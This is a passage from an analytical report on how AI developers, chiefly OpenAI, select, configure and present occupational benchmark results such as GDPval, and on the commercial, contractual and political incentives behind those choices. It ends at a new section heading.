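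The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. Microsoft disclosed this restriction and said it wanted to measure unaided human ability. But the model had been trained on an enormous amount of medical literature, so taking away the doctors' books did not make the comparison equal. The doctors were also generalists, and the journal publishes these cases because they are hard, often for specialists too. A family doctor would refer many of these patients to someone else. The 20% is a valid result for generalists without their tools. The study does not show how far AI outperforms doctors as they normally work, because it had no second group with normal access to references and colleagues. Microsoft acknowledged that it still needed to test the system on everyday cases.

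Comparisons with humans can also mislead when they rely on existing scores instead of having people take a new test. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in many US states, and estimated that this put the model at about the 90th percentile of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced a percentile this high to a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July and who score well below the general population of candidates. He then recalculated the percentile for other groups.

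| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The model's answers were the same in every row. For a client comparing GPT-4 with a lawyer, the last row is the most useful because it leaves out people who failed the exam, who can't practise law. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded, so the figures in the essay column may be too high.

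GPT-4's score of 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, so it could pass, as OpenAI claimed. The claim that it did better than nine out of ten candidates, which OpenAI had labelled an estimate, did not hold up, but Martínez's paper came out about a year after the announcement, when the "top 10%" figure had already been widely repeated.

### Letting an AI do the grading

Because experts are slow and expensive, OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and criteria written by experts, and picks the better deliverable. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, partly because the grader has no internet access, can run only Python code and handles non-speech audio poorly.

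The grader agreed with the experts less than its average suggests when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. A developer that used its own model to grade its newest release would therefore be relying on the grader where it is least trustworthy. OpenAI said at the launch that the grader was not reliable enough to replace experts.

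A gap of five points sounds small, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index, where the automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Its judge was an advanced AI agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on four earlier models by adjusting a single threshold until it matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given those models overall. Then they applied it to two newer models:

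| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.8, it was 2.3 times too high at the chosen threshold and about 2.5 times too high across the range of reasonable thresholds. The judge still preserved the order of the models almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and placed both new models well above the older ones.

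A judge can be this wrong about the total and still be right about most projects. Of GPT-5.5's deliverables for the index's 240 projects, human evaluators accepted 15 and the AI judge accepted 43. If those 43 included all 15 that the humans accepted, the judge wrongly accepted 28 and was right about the other 212 projects, or 88%, yet it nearly tripled the score. When almost every deliverable is a failure, nearly all of a judge's mistakes will come from accepting failed work, which raises the score. On GDPval, where models now win often, a judge's mistakes are more likely to cancel out or even lower the score, unless the judge consistently prefers work by AI.

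The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the difficulty of judging. To assess a 3D model or an edited video, the judge has to open the files in professional software, use it competently and look at the work as a client would. Today's agents are weak at these skills. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the mismatch, but a judge that can't reliably operate the software may look only at the picture.

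The calibration probably made things worse. The researchers set the threshold on models whose work was nearly always unacceptable, and often visibly so. Newer models produce work that looks finished even when it isn't, so a threshold strict enough for the older models accepted too much unfinished work. If so, an AI judge needs to be checked against human graders again whenever a much better model appears, which removes some of the savings.

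AI judges do better when the question is narrower. In Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, and a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the answers against one criterion at a time. It agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). The answers are text, so the judge doesn't have to open a CAD program, and "does the answer mention the filing deadline?" is easier to settle than "would a client pay for this?". But such a judge credits or penalises only what the experts listed.

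It therefore matters who graded a published result. OpenAI said that expert human judges produced GPT-5.2's 70.9% but did not say who judged GPT-5.4. If an AI judge was involved, the Remote Labor Index results are a reason to trust GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2 more than its 83.0% score. GDPval-AA relies on an AI judge but only ranks the models, so it depends less on how accurately the judge rates the quality of the work.

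## Choosing the settings and the results to publish

After scoring a model, a developer must decide which results to publish, where to put them and which of several runs should represent the model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-5.6* (2026), ends with 39 rows of benchmark results, five of them under the heading "Professional". Most readers will see only the few results that OpenAI discusses in the text above those rows.

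### OpenAI's GDPval results across five releases

OpenAI reported GDPval prominently for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In July 2026 it switched to GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, and in September it reported neither.

| Model | Release | What OpenAI published | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GDPval, 70.9% wins or ties | Headline claim |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | GDPval, 83.0% wins or ties | Top table and text |
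| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GDPval, 84.9% wins or ties | Top table and text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Elo rating of 1,747.8 | Detailed table only |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No GDPval result | None |

In the top table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 80.3%, and well ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 67.3%.

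In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, was rated 11.8 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GDPval-AA v2, where Fable 5 had 1,759.6. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 52% of the time. OpenAI left this result in the detailed table and featured Agents' Last Exam, a new test of long professional projects, in the opening text. Sol scored 53.6 on that test, 13.1 points ahead of Fable 5.

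OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval row. Its "Professional" table covers office automation, computer-aided design, web research, reading sheet music for string quartets, and two internal tests. GDPval may still contribute indirectly to the page's results through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, since OpenAI listed GDPval-AA in April as one of the index's ten tests. Astra scored 61.2 on a later version of the index, behind all three Claude models in the table.

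### Why OpenAI may have dropped GDPval

OpenAI gives no reason on the July or September launch page, so any explanation is a guess.

GDPval scores may have been nearing their ceiling. The score rose by 12.1 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 but by only 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. If OpenAI still used the 220 public tasks, the standard error at this level is about 2.4 points, so the second gain is hard to tell from chance. The more expensive Pro versions also scored slightly lower than the standard ones for GPT-5.4 (82.0% against 83.0%) and GPT-5.5 (82.3% against 84.9%), though GPT-5.2 Pro had scored higher than GPT-5.2. If a more expensive version no longer scores higher, the test probably can't separate the best models. But OpenAI doesn't always drop a test when scores are high. Its Astra page still reports GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose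 from 94.6% to 96.0%.

Expert grading is also slow. The 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each, would keep 50 experts busy for a full working week, and they can't start until the model is nearly final. Cost matters less, because about $79,000 is little for a company launching a flagship model, and the cost was no lower in March and April, when OpenAI did publish the expert-graded figure.

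GDPval's design is a better reason to replace it. A model gets one attempt at each task with all the context supplied, while developers now sell agents that work for hours. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Lu et al., 2026) argues that widely used benchmarks fail to measure sustained performance on real, valuable work. Its new test appeared in June, and OpenAI adopted it in July. GDPval's limits explain why OpenAI added the new test, but not why it dropped GDPval, since it could have reported both.

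The comparison with Fable 5 may have influenced the placement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reported that Sol also trailed Fable 5 overall on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of realistic office tasks, although Sol's presentations earned the highest rating of any model. So Fable 5 led on two outside tests of office work, and OpenAI featured a third on which its own model had a large lead. But OpenAI did not hide all its unfavorable results. It acknowledged in the opening text that Sol was behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, though within one point, and its tables include SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test on which Sol scored 64.6% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

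OpenAI most likely retired its own GDPval because it was old and nearly saturated, and Sol's narrow loss on GDPval-AA probably made it easy to leave that result out of the text. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, whereas Agents' Last Exam scores it against a reference answer. Whatever the motive, neither the July nor the September page has a figure for how often the model matches professionals across occupations, the figure that made GDPval newsworthy.

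### Partial credit

Agents' Last Exam gives each model an average score, which includes partial credit for unfinished projects, and a full-pass rate. Sol averaged 53.6 out of 100 and fully passed 30.6% of projects, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the University of California research centre that runs the test. OpenAI featured the average, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that Sol completes more than half of the projects.

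OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 59.3% for Astra. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the test, lists that score next to a pass rate of 34.2% on its archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*. Both numbers are legitimate. Partial credit counts work that a client can still use, such as a nearly finished spreadsheet they can repair, but the pass rate is closer to what people mean when they say that AI can do a job.

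Which model is ahead can depend on whether a developer reports the average score or the pass rate. On a newer version of the test, Astra has the higher average score (73.1% against 71.6% for Claude Opus 5.5), but Opus 5.5 has the higher pass rate (43.4% against 42.6%, a difference of one task out of 122).

### Reasoning effort

Under the Astra tables, OpenAI notes that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A developer that runs a model at several effort levels and publishes the best result will sometimes publish a score that is high by chance. Suppose a model's true score is the same at five effort levels and each run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points above the true score on average, which is more than GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 on GDPval.

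The rule also favours models tested at more settings. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers ran the model only at high effort because they had little time before the launch. Opus 5's maximum therefore comes from a single effort level, and the model might have scored higher at the next level up.

A higher effort setting does not always raise the score. In the text of the GPT-5.6 page, Sol scores 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, but in the table it scores 52.7%. Berkeley RDI attributes the 53.6 to the "xhigh" setting. The table may show the run at "max", one level higher, though OpenAI does not label it. At medium effort, Sol was 11.4 points ahead of Fable 5, which puts Sol at 51.9. A buyer who chose medium over xhigh would therefore lose less than two points on this test.

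According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company tests safety at the lowest effort settings it deploys, to capture "the vast majority of usage", and tests capabilities at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. Testing capabilities at maximum effort makes sense if the aim is to find out how dangerous a model could be, but by OpenAI's own account, most people use settings well below that.

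A developer can also change which configuration it reports from one announcement to the next. In July, OpenAI claimed a record 92.2% for Sol on the web-research test BrowseComp, using the "ultra" configuration, in which four agents work in parallel. A single agent scored 90.4%, and OpenAI lists that score for Sol on the Astra page. Astra's 91.5% therefore looks like an improvement over Sol, but it is lower than the 92.2% OpenAI had advertised two months earlier.

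### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Changing the prompt is easy and can affect results as much as a new model. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by about five points by improving the prompt, without retraining the model. A five-point gain between two releases could therefore come from the model, the prompt or both, and readers can't tell which if the announcement omits the prompt.

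OpenAI published one of its prompts, which it used on the coding test FrontierCode. It told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". It printed the instructions in a footnote and said that they resemble those in its coding product, Codex, and that it had not optimized them for the test. Readers can therefore judge whether using them was fair. With these instructions, Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the test, and Fable 5 scored 64.9%.

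Tools have larger effects. GDP.pdf, a test separate from GDPval, has 100 prompts about real PDF documents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of it, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. In July, OpenAI listed Sol at 30.7% and Fable 5 at 29.8%. That 0.9-point lead is a poor guide to which model a company should buy for reading documents, because Python tools nearly tripled Fable 5's score.

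A harness effect also appears in work close to a financial analyst's. MBABench 2.0 tests AI agents on 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which also lists results from other tests, reports that Astra passes 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, both OpenAI products. The listing doesn't give the effort settings, and the difference is only about eight tasks, so the exact ratio could be partly luck. Still, an employer who buys ChatGPT because of the Codex result may get worse performance than expected.

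The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, although it tests puzzles, not occupational tasks. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch figures, contrasts this with 63% from the people who run the test. OpenAI says that it used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that entrants use different configurations, which can vary in persistent memory, for example.

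The harness therefore seems to add about 37 points. Sol's score in the same row is 7.8%, which OpenAI had already published in July, before it introduced the new harness for Astra. If Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 63% both come from the standard setup, the better model adds even more, about 55 points. OpenAI's row combines the two gains, and only the footnote gives readers a reason to separate them.

Developers can reasonably test a model with a good harness, because customers use models inside software and a bare model may underperform for reasons any competent engineer would fix. But the comparison is unfair if only one model in a results table is tested with one.

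### Fable 5 gained eight points between two tables

OpenAI listed Fable 5 at 40.5% on Agents' Last Exam in July and at 48.7% in September. Sol's September score of 53.6% was the same as its headline figure in July, so its lead over Fable 5 shrank from 13.1 points to 4.9. OpenAI doesn't comment on the change.

The July figure came from a period when Anthropic's safeguards screened each request to Fable 5 for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When the safeguards flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, or the user got no answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and that Anthropic's software recorded the switch in a separate log that testers had to search. Huang (2026), a member of the team behind the test, announced in June that the team had confirmed the switch to the older model.

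The substitution probably explains only part of the low score. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered alone, barely above its overall 22.0%, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. Fable 5 might have done much better on the tasks it never got to answer, but the published results can't show whether it would have.

A more ordinary explanation is that the two tables used runs from different dates. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that Fable 5 was already on the test's leaderboard in June, so OpenAI may have taken its July figure from that first run and its September figure from a later one. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for a while, which may have prevented a new run in time for the July table. However, neither table gives the dates of its runs.

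The effort setting may also have played a part. OpenAI labelled the July result "adaptive reasoning", while the September tables use the best score at any effort level. Fable 5's re-release is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic had added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* found that the re-released model scored 43.3% on its test of professional services, against 43.6% originally, but dropped from about 65.5% to 54.8% on its coding test. A model re-released under the same name can therefore score much lower on some tasks even when its score on office work barely changes.

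Safeguards complicate every comparison with these models, because testers must decide how to score a refusal. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports two sets of scores for the next version, one counting answers from substitute models normally and the other counting them as failures. The Legal Research Bench score barely changes, from 55.29% to 54.33%, while the SRE Bench score, where substitutes helped on three quarters of the tasks, falls from 22.90% to 10.69%. The treatment of refusals hardly matters for a law firm, but it could decide whether a biology lab can use the model, since the original Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

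OpenAI treated Fable inconsistently across the Astra tables, though it disclosed what it did. It left Fable out of three life-science tests because the model refuses most of the questions. For two other tests, the scores under "Fable" come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. That column therefore mixes scores from a product anyone can buy with scores from one most people can't.

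### Internal tests

OpenAI also reports tests that nobody else can run. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on spreadsheet tasks that a junior investment banker might do. OpenAI reported management consulting tasks for GPT-5.6, and design and data science tasks for Astra.

| Internal test | Launch page | OpenAI's newest model | OpenAI's previous model | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
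| Investment banking | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 87.3% | Not yet released |
| Management consulting | GPT-5.6 | 43.2% | 31.3% | 35.5% |
| Design | GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Data science | GPT-6 Astra | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

The pages give no task counts, sample tasks or grading methods for the consulting, design and data science tests. Readers can't tell whether 43.2% on consulting is the share of projects a client would accept or an average of partial marks. They also can't follow a trend, because the tests change from one release to the next. Replacing the banking test was reasonable, since scores had risen from 68.4% for GPT-5.2 to 88.5% for GPT-5.5 and newer models would have had little room to improve. But the published results no longer show whether GPT-5.6 or Astra is better at banking than GPT-5.5.

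The choice of competing models also affects how strong a developer's results look. In the Astra tables, OpenAI compares its results on its internal design and data science tests with Fable 5 only, and leaves the cells for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 empty. The same table includes scores for both newer models on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. OpenAI may have lacked time to run the internal tests on them. But Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5 scored 17.4%, so comparing with the older model can make OpenAI's results look much better.

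An advantage of internal tests over public ones is that rivals can't train on them. But the developer has seen the tasks, and outsiders must trust it to have kept them out of training. The figures are probably most useful to OpenAI itself, for deciding whether a new model is better than the last.

Launch pages also include results from customers' tests. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI quoted a customer that had scored the model at 91% on BigLaw Bench, a legal test by the AI company Harvey. Vals AI later measured Fable 5.1, a newer model from a rival, at 6.67% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The tests differ in difficulty and probably in scoring, and neither score is wrong. A developer that wants to publish a result on legal work can choose between a test with scores near 90% and one with scores below 10%.

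### Comparing tables from different developers

Developers also adjust public tests, which makes it risky to copy a rival's score into a table. The system card for Fable 5.1, a technical report that accompanies the model, gives Anthropic's results on two modified tests. Anthropic changed the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and made three modifications to BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. On the Astra page, OpenAI rejected the modified version of OSWorld 2.0 and used scores that the test's creators had reproduced under official settings. For BenchCAD, it kept the scores from Anthropic's modified version and added a footnote. OpenAI lists Astra at 95.9% and Fable 5.1 at 84.3%, but doesn't say whether the modifications raised or lowered Fable 5.1's score.

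OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and notes that its scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards. Using one procedure for every model is better than mixing procedures, but the grader was GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. AI judges often favour their own developer's style, so the scores of 63.4% for Astra and 58.1% for Fable 5.1 should be checked with another grader.

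A shared leaderboard removes some of these problems. Snorkel AI's page for version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the same 122 tasks:

| Model | Developer | Effort | Harness | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | Claude Code | 43.4% | 71.6% |
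| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | Codex | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | High | Muse Code | 38.5% | 68.4% |

Each row describes a model together with its harness, the software it ran in. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models ran in their own companies' harnesses, and Google's ran in one supplied with the benchmark. The top three results are within four tasks of each other, so a different harness or another run could easily reorder them.

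Astra's score rose from 59.3% on version 1 of the test to 73.1% on this version. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 53.6% to 48.4%, although at a different effort setting. Astra's lead over Sol grew from about 6 points to about 25 when the set of tasks changed. A journalist who compares a score from September with one from November needs the version number, but launch coverage often omits it. Only two of the test's 122 tasks cover law, so none of these results supports a claim about lawyers.

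Launch pages can change after publication. Engadget's launch report gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. OpenAI's page now shows 99.9% and 57.9%. OpenAI seems to have revised the numbers, and the page has no note about the change. The differences are small, but someone who checks the article against the page could wrongly conclude that the journalist made a mistake.

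### What a complete disclosure would contain

Most of the information a reader needs already exists in the developer's records, so publishing it would cost little. For each occupation-level result, the developer should state:

- the exact model, including its safeguards, and how often a different model answered in its place
- the version of the test, the number of tasks and the date of the run
- the effort setting, with the scores at every setting tried and not only the best
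- the prompt, tools and harness, and the score in the product that customers will use if that is different
- wins, ties and losses separately, or the full-pass rate next to any average with partial credit
- who graded the work, how many comparisons they made and how often they agreed
- who ran each rival's model, at which settings, and whether anyone had modified the test
- for internal tests, the number of tasks, a few samples and the scoring method, and preferably access for an outside tester
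- every occupational test that the developer ran before the release, including those with disappointing results

The last item is the hardest to verify, because only the developer knows what it ran. As a practical substitute, a developer can report every occupational test from its previous announcement again or explain why it dropped the test. OpenAI could have explained GDPval's absence from the GPT-5.6 page in one sentence, and included the final score if it had one.

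## Who gains from a favourable result, and who answers for a false one

Publishing fuller results would take a developer little staff time, but a weaker-looking figure could drive away customers and investors. Developers also have reasons not to look too capable, and advertising and securities laws limit what they can claim. Executives have stated some of these motives publicly, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote one into a contract. Outsiders infer the other motives from who stands to gain, which is weaker evidence.

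### Selling AI as labour

A comparison with professionals lets a customer weigh the price of software against a salary. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, it reported that leading models could finish the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* repeated the figure with OpenAI's caveat that it covers only the model's running time and usage fees, not the human work involved. Axios also explained that companies wanted such figures because their leaders were trying to justify spending on AI without good tools for measuring the returns.

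OpenAI sells its models for professional work. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, the company called Astra state of the art on such work and said it could fill in forms, update customer records and create spreadsheets. The hope of sales may have influenced which results OpenAI published, but that is an inference. It could explain the company's move away from GDPval, though the test's age would explain the move at least as well.

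### Raising money

Investors have committed very large sums in the expectation that AI will earn a great deal. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion and announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

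Such revenue would most obviously come from paid work, so a high occupational score should help a developer raise money or sell shares to the public. However, Microsoft's announcement mentions no benchmark, and a large investor can test the models itself. The effect is probably stronger on people who buy listed shares and rely on headlines. Markets react to claims about AI and jobs. According to a MarketWatch story carried by Morningstar, a Citrini Research report that described AI wiping out white-collar employment "shook markets" a few months before April 2026.

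Employees have a stake as well. Writing in *AI & Tech Brief* in July, Guggenheim (2026) described many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. So some of the people who run the tests and write the announcements probably gain when their employer's valuation rises. That is true of staff at most technology companies, and it doesn't show that anyone altered a result.

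### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI has another reason to measure its models against professionals. Its charter, first published in 2018, commits the company to making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many other definitions refer to general reasoning or the full range of human abilities, but because OpenAI's refers to work, a test of professional work can be used to measure how close the company is to its goal.

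The GDPval paper's first author, Tejal Patwardhan, told Axios at the launch that testing models on real work was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI".

Even a very high GDPval score would not show that a model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. "Outperform" excludes ties, but OpenAI counts them in GDPval's headline figure. "Highly autonomous" is hard to reconcile with a test that supplies all the context in the prompt. And "most economically valuable work" includes the physical and interpersonal work that GDPval leaves out. When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business. Astra's launch page included no GDPval result.

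### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years the word AGI also had financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

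The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, and the two companies apparently used a different one. In December 2024, The Information reported that their 2023 agreement defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a model could have beaten professionals in every GDPval comparison without triggering the clause.

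The October 2025 agreement changed who would decide. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it. According to Microsoft, the following depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
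- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 in any case, including models developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they would want outsiders to decide. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the evidence they would examine. Occupation-level results would have been obvious evidence, especially as OpenAI had released GDPval a month earlier, but neither company linked GDPval to the panel. In February 2026 they said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

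Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause is gone, and the wording is hard to read any other way. If they are right, OpenAI no longer has a contractual reason to declare AGI.

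OpenAI also seems to be giving the term less weight elsewhere. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. But the charter's definition was still on OpenAI's website when Astra came out.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, such as job losses. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises the account. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left in September 2025 and described in an internal farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other team member had left. Gizmodo's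 *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is best known for political damage control.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covers both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied internally that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. His message shows that a senior executive wanted OpenAI to consider more than accuracy when publishing research on sensitive topics, though it is far from an admission of censorship.

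Miles Brundage's earlier departure gives the account some support. Brundage, who had led policy research, left in October 2024 and wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI's high profile made it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He also gave other reasons, including a wish to work on issues that affect the whole industry, and still called OpenAI an exciting place to work.

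Much of WIRED's account relies on unnamed sources, but the two internal messages are specific. The dispute was about research on AI's effects, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo mentions GDPval or any other test score. The dispute is therefore evidence that OpenAI weighs public reaction before publishing economic research, but only indirect evidence about its benchmarks.

Criticism continued in January 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026), citing the Financial Times, noted complaints that Chatterji's department did selective research that supports OpenAI's technology. In April OpenAI published a study with some unwelcome numbers. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that it sorted more than 900 occupations into four groups:

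| Group | Share of jobs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest near-term automation risk | 18% | Bookkeepers |
| Employment could shrink, though people still lead the work | 24% | HR specialists |
| Employment could grow because of AI | 12% | Software developers |
| Least immediate change | 46% | Teachers |

The paper cautions that the groups "are not job loss forecasts". Unemployment had risen less in its highest-risk group than in its least affected one, a finding that suits OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless warned in its summary that this does not prove AI has no effect, because the first signs may appear in hiring or wages. In an opening note to *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), Chatterji wrote that the team wanted neither to overstate immediate disruption nor to understate the long-run impact. OpenAI would not have published this if it had banned all bad news, although the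 WIRED account did not claim that it had.

In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, which offers each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using company data. "Appropriate context" is vague enough to allow the kind of pressure that Cunningham described, and OpenAI doesn't say in the call for proposals what happens when it and a researcher disagree.

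Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also hired prominent academic economists. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype.

### Reasons to look less capable

A very high occupational score can also hurt a developer, because people hear that their jobs are at risk and ask politicians to act. By July 2026, according to Guggenheim, more than 200 economists and AI figures were urging action on the disruption AI may cause, and a moratorium on new data centres was gaining support among Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Developers need data centres to train and run their models, so a moratorium would also threaten their business.

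OpenAI wants employers to buy its product and workers not to fear it, and its public statements reflect both aims. At the GDPval launch, Chatterji told Axios that models could do more and more of the work people do now, but that the value came from AI "as a complement to workers". This may well be right, but it is also the most convenient position for the company.

Anthropic has been much more willing to alarm people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work. eWeek reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Such a warning could be candour, advertising for a powerful product, or lobbying, so outsiders can't infer the motive from how alarming it is.

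A developer can also gain from publishing a loss. In its first GDPval paper, OpenAI ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5, and Axios pointed out that OpenAI had also tested other companies' models. Readers who have seen a company lose on its own test have more reason to believe it when it later reports a win, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. OpenAI has not said that it had this in mind, and the researchers may simply have published what they found. Either way, the published loss is good evidence that OpenAI did not rig the first version of the test in its own favour, but much weaker evidence about what it chose to publish a year later, when it had stopped reporting GDPval.

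### The "robot lawyer" case

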